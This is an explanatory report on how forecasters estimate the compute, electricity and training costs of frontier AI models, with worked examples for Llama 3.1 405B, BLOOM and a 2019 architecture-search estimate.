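# Modelling the energy and cost trajectories of AI systems when forecasting capability

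## The quantities a forecast has to connect

A forecast of AI capability estimates what AI systems will be able to do at some future date. In most quantitative forecasts, the forecaster projects how much computation (*compute*) developers will buy, allows for improvements in method, and then estimates performance from the past relation between compute and test results. Compute requires chips, which take money to buy and electricity to run. So a forecast of capability usually contains a forecast of budgets and power supply, even when the forecaster doesn't state it.

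Energy and cost matter at the start of this chain because they limit the compute a developer can get. A budget limits how many chips the developer can buy, and a grid connection limits how many it can run, however large the budget. They matter again at the end because somebody has to pay each time the finished system does a job. A system that closes a firm's monthly accounts for $5,000 and one that does it for $5 would get the same mark on a bookkeeping test, but only the cheaper one would compete with many bookkeepers on price. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *From AGI to ASI* that even if the best systems stopped improving, falling running costs would put abilities that now need very large budgets within almost anyone's reach. They also caution that more advanced systems may need far more compute, which could offset much of the saving.

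### Where the practice came from

Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, complained that people arguing about technological unemployment or runaway machine intelligence relied on implicit models of progress that were too vague to test. Forecasts at the time typically tried to predict when "human-level AI" would arrive. Brundage asked for models with explicit inputs, including hardware as an independent variable with its own uncertainty.

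Brundage also listed the ways hardware and software interact. Faster hardware raises the performance that a given algorithm can reach, and better software lets developers spread a job over more machines. Either one gets the same job done sooner. Faster hardware also lets researchers run more experiments and so find better algorithms earlier. Hardware and algorithmic trends are therefore not independent, which complicates later forecasts that multiply them. Brundage wanted the model to include demand as well, meaning what sort of system people would accept, at what price and with what reliability.

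Five years later, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, ran a Delphi study, a procedure in which experts answer questions, see the pooled answers and then score them. They invited 32 experts; 15 took part and 12 gave scores from 1 to 5. The research question "what are the most useful indicators", which had compute and investment among its examples, got a mean importance of 4.10. Extrapolation got 4.07 as a method, from only six raters, and hybrids of statistics and judgement scored highest of the methods, at 4.52. These samples are tiny, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that the participants selected themselves. Even so, they seem right that extrapolating a trend is easy, and that the hard part is finding an indicator that has enough data and also tracks something a decision maker cares about.

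### Compute and its uses

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers as a computer stores them, such as 3.7 × 0.42. A person doing one every second on a pocket calculator, without stopping, would do about 32 million in a year. FLOP/s is the rate at which these operations are done, and it differs from FLOP as speed differs from distance. People often confuse the two. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research organisation Epoch AI, defines FLOP in a footnote as operations "per second", although its equations for training use FLOP as a count.

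Developers use compute for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs are good. Inference means running the trained model to produce answers. In this report, training compute means the total FLOP of the final training run, excluding earlier experiments unless a source explicitly includes them. *GATE* describes training as a fixed cost whose product anyone with a copy can reuse, and inference as a cost incurred at every use. The two are partial substitutes, since a smaller model that runs for longer can sometimes match a larger one.

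Language models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word letter is about 400 tokens. The compute an answer takes depends on the number of tokens and the kind of model. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate working before it answers, sometimes pages for a one-line reply. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them.

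A model class is a group of models that share a purpose, modality, architecture or way of being used. A class might follow its own trend, so forecasters have to decide whether to forecast it separately. Some writers use "frontier model" to mean the most capable models at the time of release, while others mean the most compute-intensive, which are not necessarily the same models.

### Electricity and money

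Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time. A 2,000-watt kettle that boils for three minutes uses 100 watt-hours. Engineers also measure energy in joules; one joule is one watt for one second, so a watt-hour is 3,600 joules. A forecaster needs both quantities, because the grid connection limits power and the electricity bill depends mostly on energy.

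Three ratios link a chip's data sheet to what a developer really gets and pays:

- **Utilisation** is the share of a chip's peak FLOP/s that a job achieves. Chips wait for data and for each other. A car built for 200 km/h that averages 80 on its daily route has a utilisation of 40 percent.
- **Power usage effectiveness (PUE)** is a data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. A site that draws 12 megawatts and delivers 10 to the machines has a PUE of 1.2. Cooling and conversion losses take the rest.
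- **Amortised cost** is the part of the hardware's purchase price that one job has to bear. If a $40,000 van lasts eight years, a one-year delivery contract bears $5,000 of it.

### Better methods: algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same result with less compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) relates algorithmic efficiency to the compute needed to train or run a model at a given level of performance. A method that reaches the same performance with half the compute is twice as efficient. Growth in this efficiency is called algorithmic progress.

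Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured algorithmic efficiency by taking the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as a fixed target and counting the FLOP that later designs needed to reach it. One of these, GoogLeNet, needed 11 times fewer passes through the training images but about 2.6 times more FLOP per pass, a net gain of 4.3 times after rounding. The results are sensitive to training choices. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its makers had stopped there, the largest gain in the study would have been about a third smaller. Smoothing one training setting often raised the measured efficiency of the newer models by a factor of two to four. Efficiency also improved faster in translation than in image recognition.

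Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If today's methods need half as much compute as the base year's to reach the same performance, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP counts as 2 × 10²⁴ effective FLOP. Hernandez and Brown explain the idea by imagining how much compute it would have taken to scale up the old methods, with no new ideas, until they matched the new models.

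*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) stresses that effective compute is a relative measure, tied to a particular model and metric. For example, a model might have four times the effective compute of GPT-4 as judged by test loss (the model's average error on text it has not seen). The same paper says effective compute is harder to measure than training compute and that there are only a few studies to draw on. A figure for effective compute is of little use without a base year and a metric.

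### Measures of capability

Researchers mostly measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. A single benchmark is poorly suited to tracking long trends, because weak models score near zero on it and a few years later every new model scores near the top. Researchers have developed two composite measures to address this problem.

The time horizon comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks and then gave models the same tasks. If a model succeeds at half of the jobs that take a programmer an hour, its 50% time horizon is one hour, even if the model itself takes much less or much more time. METR's *Task-Completion Time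 Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% time horizon, which is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

Both rest mainly on software tasks. METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times lower than those for software and research work. It puts the usual error in horizon estimates at about a factor of two in each direction.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. The principle is that of ranking pupils who sat different exams, which a school can do if enough pupils sat more than one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

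score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α the steepness of the benchmark, and σ an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent; one unit above it, with α = 1, it should score 73 percent. Ho and colleagues fitted all these numbers at once to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

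Epoch AI now uses a more elaborate statistical fit for the index and scales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Only the differences between models' scores are therefore meaningful. When the index started, Epoch AI estimated that five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon.

A single number such as the ECI doesn't show how a model's ability varies between tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fell short on one that uses images. A model built for a narrow task can get a low ECI and still be excellent at that task.

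### The chain

With the terms in place, the whole forecast fits in four lines:

- compute = spending × FLOP per dollar
- energy = compute ÷ FLOP per joule
- effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency
- capability = some function of effective compute

Every line except the last, which is an empirical claim, is true by definition as long as the units and boundaries stay the same. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states the usual assumption that capability depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute only through their product, so a 1 percent gain in either has the same effect. This may well be wrong in detail, since some improvements could help large models more than small ones. *GATE* makes the same simplification and lists it among its limitations.

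This worked example uses *GATE*'s benchmark chip, Nvidia's H100, at about $30,000 and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The other inputs are invented round numbers. A developer buys 1,000 H100s for $30 million, expects them to last four years, and trains one model on all of them for three months at 40 percent utilisation.

The run takes up a sixteenth of the chips' life, so its amortised hardware cost is about $1.9 million. The compute is 1,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.9 million seconds, or 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar of hardware cost. If each chip with its share of the server draws 1,000 watts, the machines perform 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, and the run uses about 2,200 megawatt-hours. A PUE of 1.2 brings the data centre's total to about 2,600 megawatt-hours. If the developer's methods need a quarter of the compute that base-year methods needed, the run counts as 1.3 × 10²⁵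 effective FLOP.

Most mistakes in such a calculation come from what it includes or leaves out. If it omits utilisation, the same bill seems to buy 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The $1.9 million also excludes networking, cooling equipment, electricity and staff, and *GATE* warns that large installations cost more per unit of compute than single chips do. Software improvements apply to every installed chip, but hardware improvements apply only to new purchases, so the latest chip's FLOP per dollar does not describe the whole fleet.

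A forecast can also count the same improvement twice. In 2017, entrants to a contest called DawnBench cut the price of training an image classifier to a set accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60. Hernandez and Brown point out that the drop reflects better chips, cheaper cloud services and higher utilisation as well as better algorithms. Multiplying it by a separate figure for algorithmic efficiency would therefore count the algorithmic gains twice.

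### Combining growth rates

If a quantity is the product or ratio of two others, its yearly growth factor is the product or ratio of theirs. A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year doubles every 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g months. Ho and colleagues use the same conversion for time horizons. The growth rates below are invented.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | ×2 | 12 months |
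| FLOP per dollar | ×1.5 | 20.5 months |
| Compute (2 × 1.5) | ×3 | 7.6 months |
| FLOP per joule | ×1.25 | 37 months |
| Energy (3 ÷ 1.25) | ×2.4 | 9.5 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | ×2 | 12 months |
| Effective compute (3 × 2) | ×6 | 4.6 months |

Doublings per year can be added. Spending doubles once a year and FLOP per dollar doubles 0.585 times a year, so compute doubles 1.585 times a year, or every 7.6 months (12 months divided by 1.585). Adding or averaging the doubling times would give the wrong answer.

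Claims that AI is getting more expensive and that it is getting cheaper can both be true in a given year. In the same table, the developer's spending doubles each year, while the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls to a third, because each dollar buys 1.5 times as many FLOP and reaching that level takes half as many. For users, the corresponding quantity is the fixed-capability price, the lowest price at which a buyer can get a stated level of performance on a given date.

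A forecaster can also work backwards from a constraint. If the electricity available for training can grow by only 1.5 times a year, then compute can grow by at most 1.5 × 1.25 (the annual gain in energy efficiency), or about 1.9 times, whatever the budget. Effective compute can then grow by at most 3.75 times a year, compared with six times in the table. If spending on chips grew by more than 1.25 times a year, there would not be enough electricity to run them all.

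Small errors in the factors quickly become large errors in the forecast. Genewein and colleagues, who multiply spending, hardware and algorithms in this way, warn that the uncertainties compound along with the growth. If each of the three yearly factors is 10 percent too high, the forecast of effective compute will be a third too high after one year and about four times the true value after five.

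## Estimating the power and energy of a training run

A forecaster can estimate a training run's electricity use in two ways. One is to multiply the number of chips by the power each draws and the length of the run. The other is to divide the run's total FLOP by the FLOP its chips achieve per joule. The two estimates would match if all the inputs were exact, but in practice some are guesses. Because the two methods depend on different guesses, it is worth doing both.

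### From the hardware

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, give the standard formula:

energy (kWh) = hours × number of processors × average watts per processor × PUE ÷ 1,000

The same product without the hours gives the power. The watts per processor are harder to set, because Nvidia's 700-watt rating for an H100 leaves out the rest of the server, which includes ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared for EPRI, an American non-profit energy research institute, says a common server with eight H100s can draw up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. For large clusters it uses about 1,500 watts per chip. That fits xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, which needed about 150 megawatts for 100,000 H100s. Since this is the demand of the whole site,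 multiplying the 1,500 watts by PUE would count the overhead twice.

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100, use about 40 percent of the power in AI data centres. Multiplying the number of H100s by 700 watts therefore gives less than half of the power the site needs.

### From the compute

This route needs a figure for what the chips achieve in practice:

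FLOP per joule = peak FLOP/s × utilisation ÷ watts per chip, including its share of the server and the cooling

If the developer hasn't published a dense language model's training compute, the usual estimate is six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per training token. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³.

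Utilisation is easy to get wrong because people define it differently. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study that trained language models on H100s, measured 558 trillion FLOP/s per chip. That is 56 percent of Nvidia's stated peak of 989 trillion for 16-bit numbers, but 70 percent of the 794.5 trillion that one engineering handbook lists as achievable. Applying the 70 percent figure to Nvidia's peak would underestimate the energy by a fifth.

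According to *MLSYSIM* (2026), a tool for modelling machine-learning hardware, the chips that trained Google's PaLM model ran at 57.8 percent of peak counting every operation they performed, and at 46.2 percent counting only those the model required. Part of the difference came from recalculating intermediate results. The six-operations rule leaves out such repeated work, so it corresponds to the lower figure.

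### Which inputs are public

Developers know nearly all of these numbers for their own runs, but outsiders rarely do and must use typical values, most of which EPRI supplies.

| Input | What outsiders usually have | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Disclosed for some models | Size of the developer's known cluster |
| Duration | Sometimes disclosed; start dates seldom | 90 to 120 days for recent large runs |
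| Power per chip | The rated maximum | Measurements on similar servers |
| PUE | Company averages from some operators | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| Training compute | Disclosed, or calculable from parameters and tokens | Comparison with similar models |
| Utilisation | Disclosed for a few models | 30 to 40 percent |

Some of the guesses rest on little evidence. EPRI estimated that xAI's Grok 3 trained for around 120 days, based on the date the cluster was online and an announcement that the main phase of training had finished. It inferred GPT-4.5's compute from OpenAI's remark that the model represented "a new order of magnitude of compute".

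### What an H100 server really draws

Many estimates assume that servers run at their rated maximum power, because outsiders have no power logs and developers often can't recover theirs months later. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy Estimation* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) tests how far off this assumption is, using 116,646 readings from nine training jobs, some for image classifiers and some for language models. Some readings came from an eight-H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and the rest came from logs that a cloud company had submitted to MLPerf, an industry benchmark, for jobs on up to 64 servers.

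No job came close to the rated 10.2 kilowatts. The highest average was 7.79 kilowatts, or 76 percent, for a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on a single server. A 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on 64 servers averaged 7.67 kilowatts per server. At the low end, an image classifier whose GPUs had to wait for data averaged 4.6 kilowatts. For comparison, an idle server drew 1.8 kilowatts, and one under a stress test drew 8.4.

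Newkirk and colleagues then fitted a formula for average server power. For language models it is

power (kW) = 1.86 + 6.89 × log x ÷ (5.11 + log x)

where x is the FLOP each server performs per training step, 1.86 is the idle power, and the logarithms are to base 10. The curve is almost flat for large jobs. Raising x from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁹ moves the prediction only from 7.0 to 7.3 kilowatts, so a forecaster who has no idea of x loses very little by assuming 7 to 8 kilowatts.

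Estimates based on the server's rated maximum differed from the measured energy of these jobs by 37 percent on average, and those based on the rating of the chips alone by 27 percent. The formula's error was 11 percent, or 5 percent on four jobs not used to fit it. (A figure caption in the same paper gives 42 and 22 percent for the two ratings.) For a demanding language-model job, the server rating is about a third too high and the chip rating about a quarter too low.

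Newkirk and colleagues consider a hypothetical 90-day training run on 20,000 H100s. Their formula gives 49 gigawatt-hours, while the server rating gives 68. Both totals seem slightly high because they include an extra 10 percent for power conversion losses that the PUE should already cover, but this hardly affects the comparison.

The measurements stop at 512 chips, but frontier runs use tens of thousands. Chips in larger clusters may spend more time waiting for one another, which would lower their average power. Training a language model also makes power fluctuate sharply as the chips pause to synchronise. Newkirk and colleagues estimate swings of about 24 megawatts within 20 milliseconds for a cluster of 80,000 chips. An energy estimate should therefore use average power, but a grid connection has to cover the peaks.

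### Llama 3.1 405B, both ways

Meta disclosed more about its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model than most developers disclose about theirs. Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), says the model was trained on "up to 16K" H100s. *MLSYSIM* gives the number as 16,384 and the utilisation as 38 to 43 percent. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of decentralised training, gives 15 trillion training tokens, and EPRI gives a duration of 90 days. The run's average power and the site's PUE are guesses.

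At the rated 1,275 watts per chip, the servers need 20.9 megawatts. A PUE between 1.1 and 1.3 raises the site's demand to between 23 and 27 megawatts. The figure of about 27 megawatts that forecasters may see for this run is the top of that range and represents peak power. If each server averages 7.7 kilowatts, as in the measurements of large language-model jobs, and the PUE is 1.2, the site averages about 19 megawatts, which comes to 41 gigawatt-hours over 90 days.

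The compute route starts from 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40 percent utilisation, each chip performs about 4.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and draws 1,155 watts (an eighth of 7.7 kilowatts, times 1.2), which works out to 3.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. Dividing the total FLOP by this figure gives 1.06 × 10¹⁴ joules, or 30 gigawatt-hours.

| | From the hardware | From the compute |
|---|---|---|
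| Chip-hours | 35.4 million | 25.6 million |
| Energy at measured server power | 41 GWh | 30 GWh |
| Energy at rated server power | 54 GWh | 39 GWh |

Both columns use the same watts per chip, so the gap comes entirely from chip-hours. At 40 percent utilisation, 16,384 chips would have finished the work in 65 days rather than 90. No utilisation within Meta's range closes the gap, because the average over the whole period would have to be 29 percent.

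A difference like this can have ordinary causes. The 16,384 chips were a maximum, and some may not have been used for the whole run. A 90-day run probably included stops and restarts, which a developer's utilisation figure may exclude. If all the missing chip-hours were idle time at 1.8 kilowatts per server, they would add less than 3 gigawatt-hours to the lower estimate. The true figure is probably between 30 and 41 gigawatt-hours. The choice between rated and measured power matters about as much as the choice of route. Multiplying the 27-megawatt peak by 90 days would give 59 gigawatt-hours, about twice the lowest estimate.

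### The architecture-search estimate of 2019

One of the best-known early estimates contained a much larger error. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) calculated the energy and emissions of several language-processing models in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. Their largest figure was for a neural architecture search, in which a program trains many candidate networks to find a good design. Google researchers had used this search to find a translation model called the Evolved Transformer, and reported that the search took 979 million training steps.

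Strubell and colleagues converted the steps into 274,120 hours on eight Nvidia P100 chips. They multiplied the hours by the machine's power draw of 1,515 watts and a PUE of 1.58 to get 656,347 kilowatt-hours. At the average emissions rate of American electricity, the search would have emitted 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes, including fuel.

Two years later, Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, re-examined the search process and the hardware and data centre on which it had run. They concluded that the 2019 energy estimate was 18.7 times too high even for an organisation with average equipment, and that the emissions estimate was 88 times too high for Google, which had more efficient chips and cleaner electricity.

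The error in the original paper appears to come from using the training speed of the *big* version of the standard Transformer. That model took 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps, and applying this rate to the whole search gives exactly the paper's 274,120 hours. For the same search on Google's TPU chips, Strubell and colleagues used the speed of the smaller *base* model, which took 10 hours per 300,000 steps on one core. Their table therefore gives a minimum cost of $942,973 on P100s and $44,055 on a TPU, a 21-fold gap that warranted checking even though TPUs were cheaper for such work.

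Strubell and colleagues estimated that a single training run of the big Transformer on eight P100s used 201 kilowatt-hours. Patterson and colleagues got 316, so the 2019 estimate was, if anything, low, and its power figure wasn't the problem. The same run took 221 kilowatt-hours in Google's Iowa data centre and 40 after a switch to TPUs, so equipment matters a great deal, but it can't explain the factor of 18.7, which was already calculated for average equipment. Most of that error must have come from the amount of work that Strubell and colleagues attributed to each step of the search.

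The figure is also easy to mistake for a figure for training one model. Once the search had found the Evolved Transformer, training it on TPUs took only about 30 kilowatt-hours. But development can use far more compute than a final run. For a model that Strubell and colleagues developed themselves, one training run took 120 hours of GPU time, while the whole project took 239,942 hours across 4,789 jobs. Anyone giving an estimate needs to specify whether it covers one training run or all of development.

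### Why power has grown by 2.2 times a year

EPRI fitted a trend to the models with the most training compute and found that the peak power of frontier runs grew by a factor of 2.2 a year from 2018 to 2025. A broader sample, the ten most compute-intensive models at any time over the past 15 years, gives a factor of 2.1 (90 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.3). Training compute grew about twice as fast. Power grew more slowly because chips did more work per joule and developers spread the work over longer runs.

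growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in chip efficiency × growth in duration)

| Factor | Growth per year | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4 to 5 times | Largest models since 2018; the central estimate is 4.2 |
| Chip efficiency | 1.26 times | 47 GPUs, 2010 to 2023 |
| | 1.4 times | Nine widely used AI chips since 2019 |
| Duration | 1.26 times | Notable models since 2010 |
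| | 1.5 times | Ten most compute-intensive models since 2018 |

If compute grows by 4.5 times a year, and chip efficiency and training duration by 1.4 times each, power grows by 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.4) = 2.3 times a year. This is close to the observed trend of 2.2, but the ranges for the inputs allow anything from 1.9 (4 ÷ 1.4 ÷ 1.5) to 3.1 (5 ÷ 1.26 ÷ 1.26). The division explains the trend, but the evidence for the trend comes from power estimates of the runs themselves. EPRI also points out that the factors come from different data sets. Using the figures for leading chips and the largest models throughout gives 4.2 ÷ (1.4 × 1.5) = 2.0.

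Spreading the same computation over a longer run reduces the power it needs but not the energy it uses. If compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year and efficiency by 1.4, the energy of a frontier run grows by a factor of 3.2 a year, while its power grows by 2.2. Forecasting electricity bills from the growth in power would therefore underestimate them by more each year.

Comparing GPT-3 with Llama 3.1 405B gives a rough check on how fast efficiency improves. *MLSYSIM* cites 1,287 megawatt-hours for GPT-3's training, or 6.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per joule. The two estimates for Llama, four years later, are 3.7 and 5.1 times higher, which implies that efficiency grew by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 a year. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest a rate near the upper end of the range in the table.

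EPRI holds server overhead, PUE and utilisation constant. This seems safe for PUE, which can't fall below 1. Further improvement could therefore cut Google's energy use by at most about 9 percent, and that of less efficient operators by about 20 percent. EPRI found no clear trend in utilisation. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers in training could in theory double the FLOP per joule, but only once.

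Duration is the factor least likely to keep growing at its current rate. At 26 percent a year, a 100-day run becomes a 400-day run in six years. EPRI cites an earlier estimate that no run should last longer than 14 or 15 months, because a competitor who started later with better chips and methods would finish at the same time with a better model. If durations stopped growing and compute kept growing at the same rate, power would have to grow 3.2-fold each year. Developers might instead accept slower growth in compute, since the factors aren't independent. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI's projection for the largest run in 2030 ranges from 4 to 16 gigawatts.

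### Clusters, sites and single runs

The growth in power can also be estimated from records of the computers themselves. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public data on about 500 systems and fits trends to those that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. The power demand of these leading systems doubled every year from 2019 to 2025 (the 90 percent interval is 1.6 to 2.2 times a year). The highest demand rose from 13 megawatts in January 2019, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Summit, to about 300 megawatts in March 2025, at an enlarged Colossus. Those two machines alone imply growth of only 1.7 times a year, so the choice of systems can change the trend considerably. Computing performance rose by 2.5 times a year and FLOP/s per watt by 1.34 times, which together imply that power grew by about 1.9 times a year. The data set covers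 only 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity, and many of its power figures are estimates based on the number and type of chips.

These results fit the trend for training runs. Across all number formats, the performance of the largest company-owned systems grew by a factor of 3.0 a year, and training durations grew by a factor of 1.4. The product is 4.2, which is the factor by which training compute grew each year.

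A forecaster who estimates a training run's power level from the largest site could overestimate it by a factor of ten. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned systems consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest known training runs required. Companies also use their clusters for experiments, smaller models and inference. Even for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta used only 16,000 of the 24,000 GPUs in the cluster.

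The distinction matters more in 2026 because sites are growing fast. According to Epoch AI, the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, a growth rate of 2.3 times a year. This measure includes only the power for computing equipment, not cooling, so it is not directly comparable with the 300 megawatts for Colossus. Announced capacity can also be far higher than the capacity in operation. EPRI's August 2025 list showed OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, reaching 1.2 gigawatts in 2026, but in April 2026 Epoch AI counted 0.3 gigawatts in operation there.

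Estimates for single runs haven't kept up. Poleg's chart *Frontier training power draw*, which follows Epoch AI's database of models, still put the largest run at "over one hundred megawatts" in August 2026. Growth of 2.2 times a year from the 150-megawatt cluster behind Grok 3 in February 2025 would have led to nearly 500 megawatts by then. Growth may have slowed, but the database can only include runs whose developers disclose enough to estimate their power, so recent ones may be missing. A run's power also isn't limited to that of the largest site, since Google has already trained Gemini models across data centres in several metropolitan areas.

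## Estimating what training costs

A training run's cost, like its energy use, depends mostly on its chip-hours. To convert these into dollars, a forecaster needs a price per chip-hour. Developers rarely publish what they pay, and a chip-hour usually costs less for a company that owns its chips than for one that rents them.

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated training costs using three methods. The amortised method adds the electricity bill to the value that the chips, servers and networking lose during the training run. The rental method multiplies the run's chip-hours by a cloud company's hourly price. The full-development method starts with the amortised cost and adds the cost of compute for experiments, failed attempts and evaluation, plus the pay of the researchers and engineers.

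### The amortised method

The calculation for the hardware has three steps:

- purchase cost per chip = chip price × server factor × network factor
- value at start = purchase cost per chip ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)
- hardware cost of the run ≈ value at start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

The server factor covers the rest of the machine and averages 1.64 for Nvidia servers. The network factor is 1.23, because the equipment that connects the servers makes up about 19 percent of a cluster's price. The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year.

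The 0.14 is the rate of depreciation, in powers of ten per year. Cottier and colleagues took it from the growth in GPU performance per dollar, reasoning that an old chip loses value because newer ones do the same work for less. At this rate, a chip is worth 72 percent of its price after one year and 52 percent after two. They ignored wear, which seems reasonable. On the 384-chip cluster that trained the language model BLOOM, one or two chips failed each week. Even if two chips had been destroyed every week, the average chip would have lasted 3.7 years.

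BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from the BigScience research collaboration, is a useful example because its makers published the chip-hours (1,161,261 on Nvidia's A100) and some information about the budget. Cottier and colleagues give $15,000 as the A100's price in 2020 and 1.66 as its server factor. The table assumes that training started in March 2022, about 1.6 years after the chips became available, that each chip had a rated power of 0.8 kilowatts, including the server, and that electricity cost 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The average power draw (75 percent of the rating) and the PUE of 1.25 come from the same study.

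| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase cost per chip | $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 | $30,600 |
| Value at start | $30,600 ÷ 10^(0.14 × 1.6) | $18,300 |
| Hardware cost | $18,300 × (1,161,261 ÷ 8,760) × 0.322 | $780,000 |
| Electricity | 1,161,261 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 1.25 × $0.08 | $70,000 |
| Total | | $850,000 |

Cottier and colleagues give their own estimate as $0.8 million in one sentence and $0.9 million in another, so the reconstruction is about right. A simpler rule, that chips lose a quarter of their purchase price every year, gives about $1.0 million for the hardware.

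The depreciation rate has a modest effect on the cost estimate. Faster depreciation lowers the chips' value at the start of the run but increases the share of that value lost during it, and the two effects partly cancel. Cottier and colleagues found that lowering the rate to 0.10 reduced their estimates by 15 percent on average, while raising it to 0.18 increased them by 10 percent.

Still, chips may have held their value better than the formula implies. An H100 bought for $30,000 in 2023 would have been worth about $15,700 in 2025 under the formula, while Epoch AI put the price of a new one that year at $26,000. The comparison is imperfect because a two-year-old chip is worth less than a new one, but the gap is large.

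### Why renting gives a higher figure

For the same BLOOM run, the rental method gives $1.99 million. The chip-hours are identical, so the estimates differ only in the hourly cost, which is about $1.71 for a rented chip and $0.73 for an owned one. Across the models in the study, rental estimates were about twice as high as amortised ones.

The rental price has to cover the building, maintenance staff, interest on loans, hours when nobody rents the chip, and the cloud company's profit. The amortised method leaves all of these out. But public rental prices exceed what large customers pay. Cottier and colleagues asked several cloud companies for quotes and found that prices were negotiable, so they used the discounted rate for a three-year commitment, even for shorter runs.

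Cottier and colleagues could check the rental and amortised methods against outside evidence for only two models. BLOOM's whole project had a budget of about €3 million, and the final run used 37 percent of the project's energy, which suggests the run cost about $1.2 million. That is above the amortised estimate and below the rental one. For Meta's OPT-175B, the training log records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million. Cottier and colleagues recommend the amortised method for frontier models, but since it fell below the outside figure for both models, its results are probably best read as low estimates.

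If a developer discloses no chip-hours, the forecaster can start from training compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

On H100s at 25 percent utilisation and $2 an hour, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $22 million. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, costs more per FLOP because the model spends much of the time generating answers, which lowers chip utilisation. It is unclear how much lower utilisation is. Denain and Wu give 5 to 20 percent in their main text but 1 to 10 percent in their appendix.

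By the previous section's estimates, training Llama 3.1 405B took between 25.6 and 35.4 million H100-hours. Assuming a price of $30,000 per H100, the average server factor, and a start in February 2024, the amortised method gives a hardware cost of $39 million to $54 million. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $2 million to $3 million. Epoch AI lists the model's training cost as $50 million. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would have cost $51 million to $71 million.

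### Growth since 2016

*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, first published by Cottier and colleagues in June 2024, estimated that the amortised cost of the final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. The sample was 45 frontier models, each among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. A revised version has 41 models and the same central estimate, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Costs based on rental prices grew at nearly the same rate, by a factor of 2.5 or 2.6 a year depending on the version.

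The growth trend is more certain than the individual cost estimates, because an error that changes every model's estimate by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. The study estimates the amortised cost of GPT-4's final training run at $40 million. Its 90 percent range for such estimates is 0.3 to 4 times the central value, which for GPT-4 means $12 million to $160 million.

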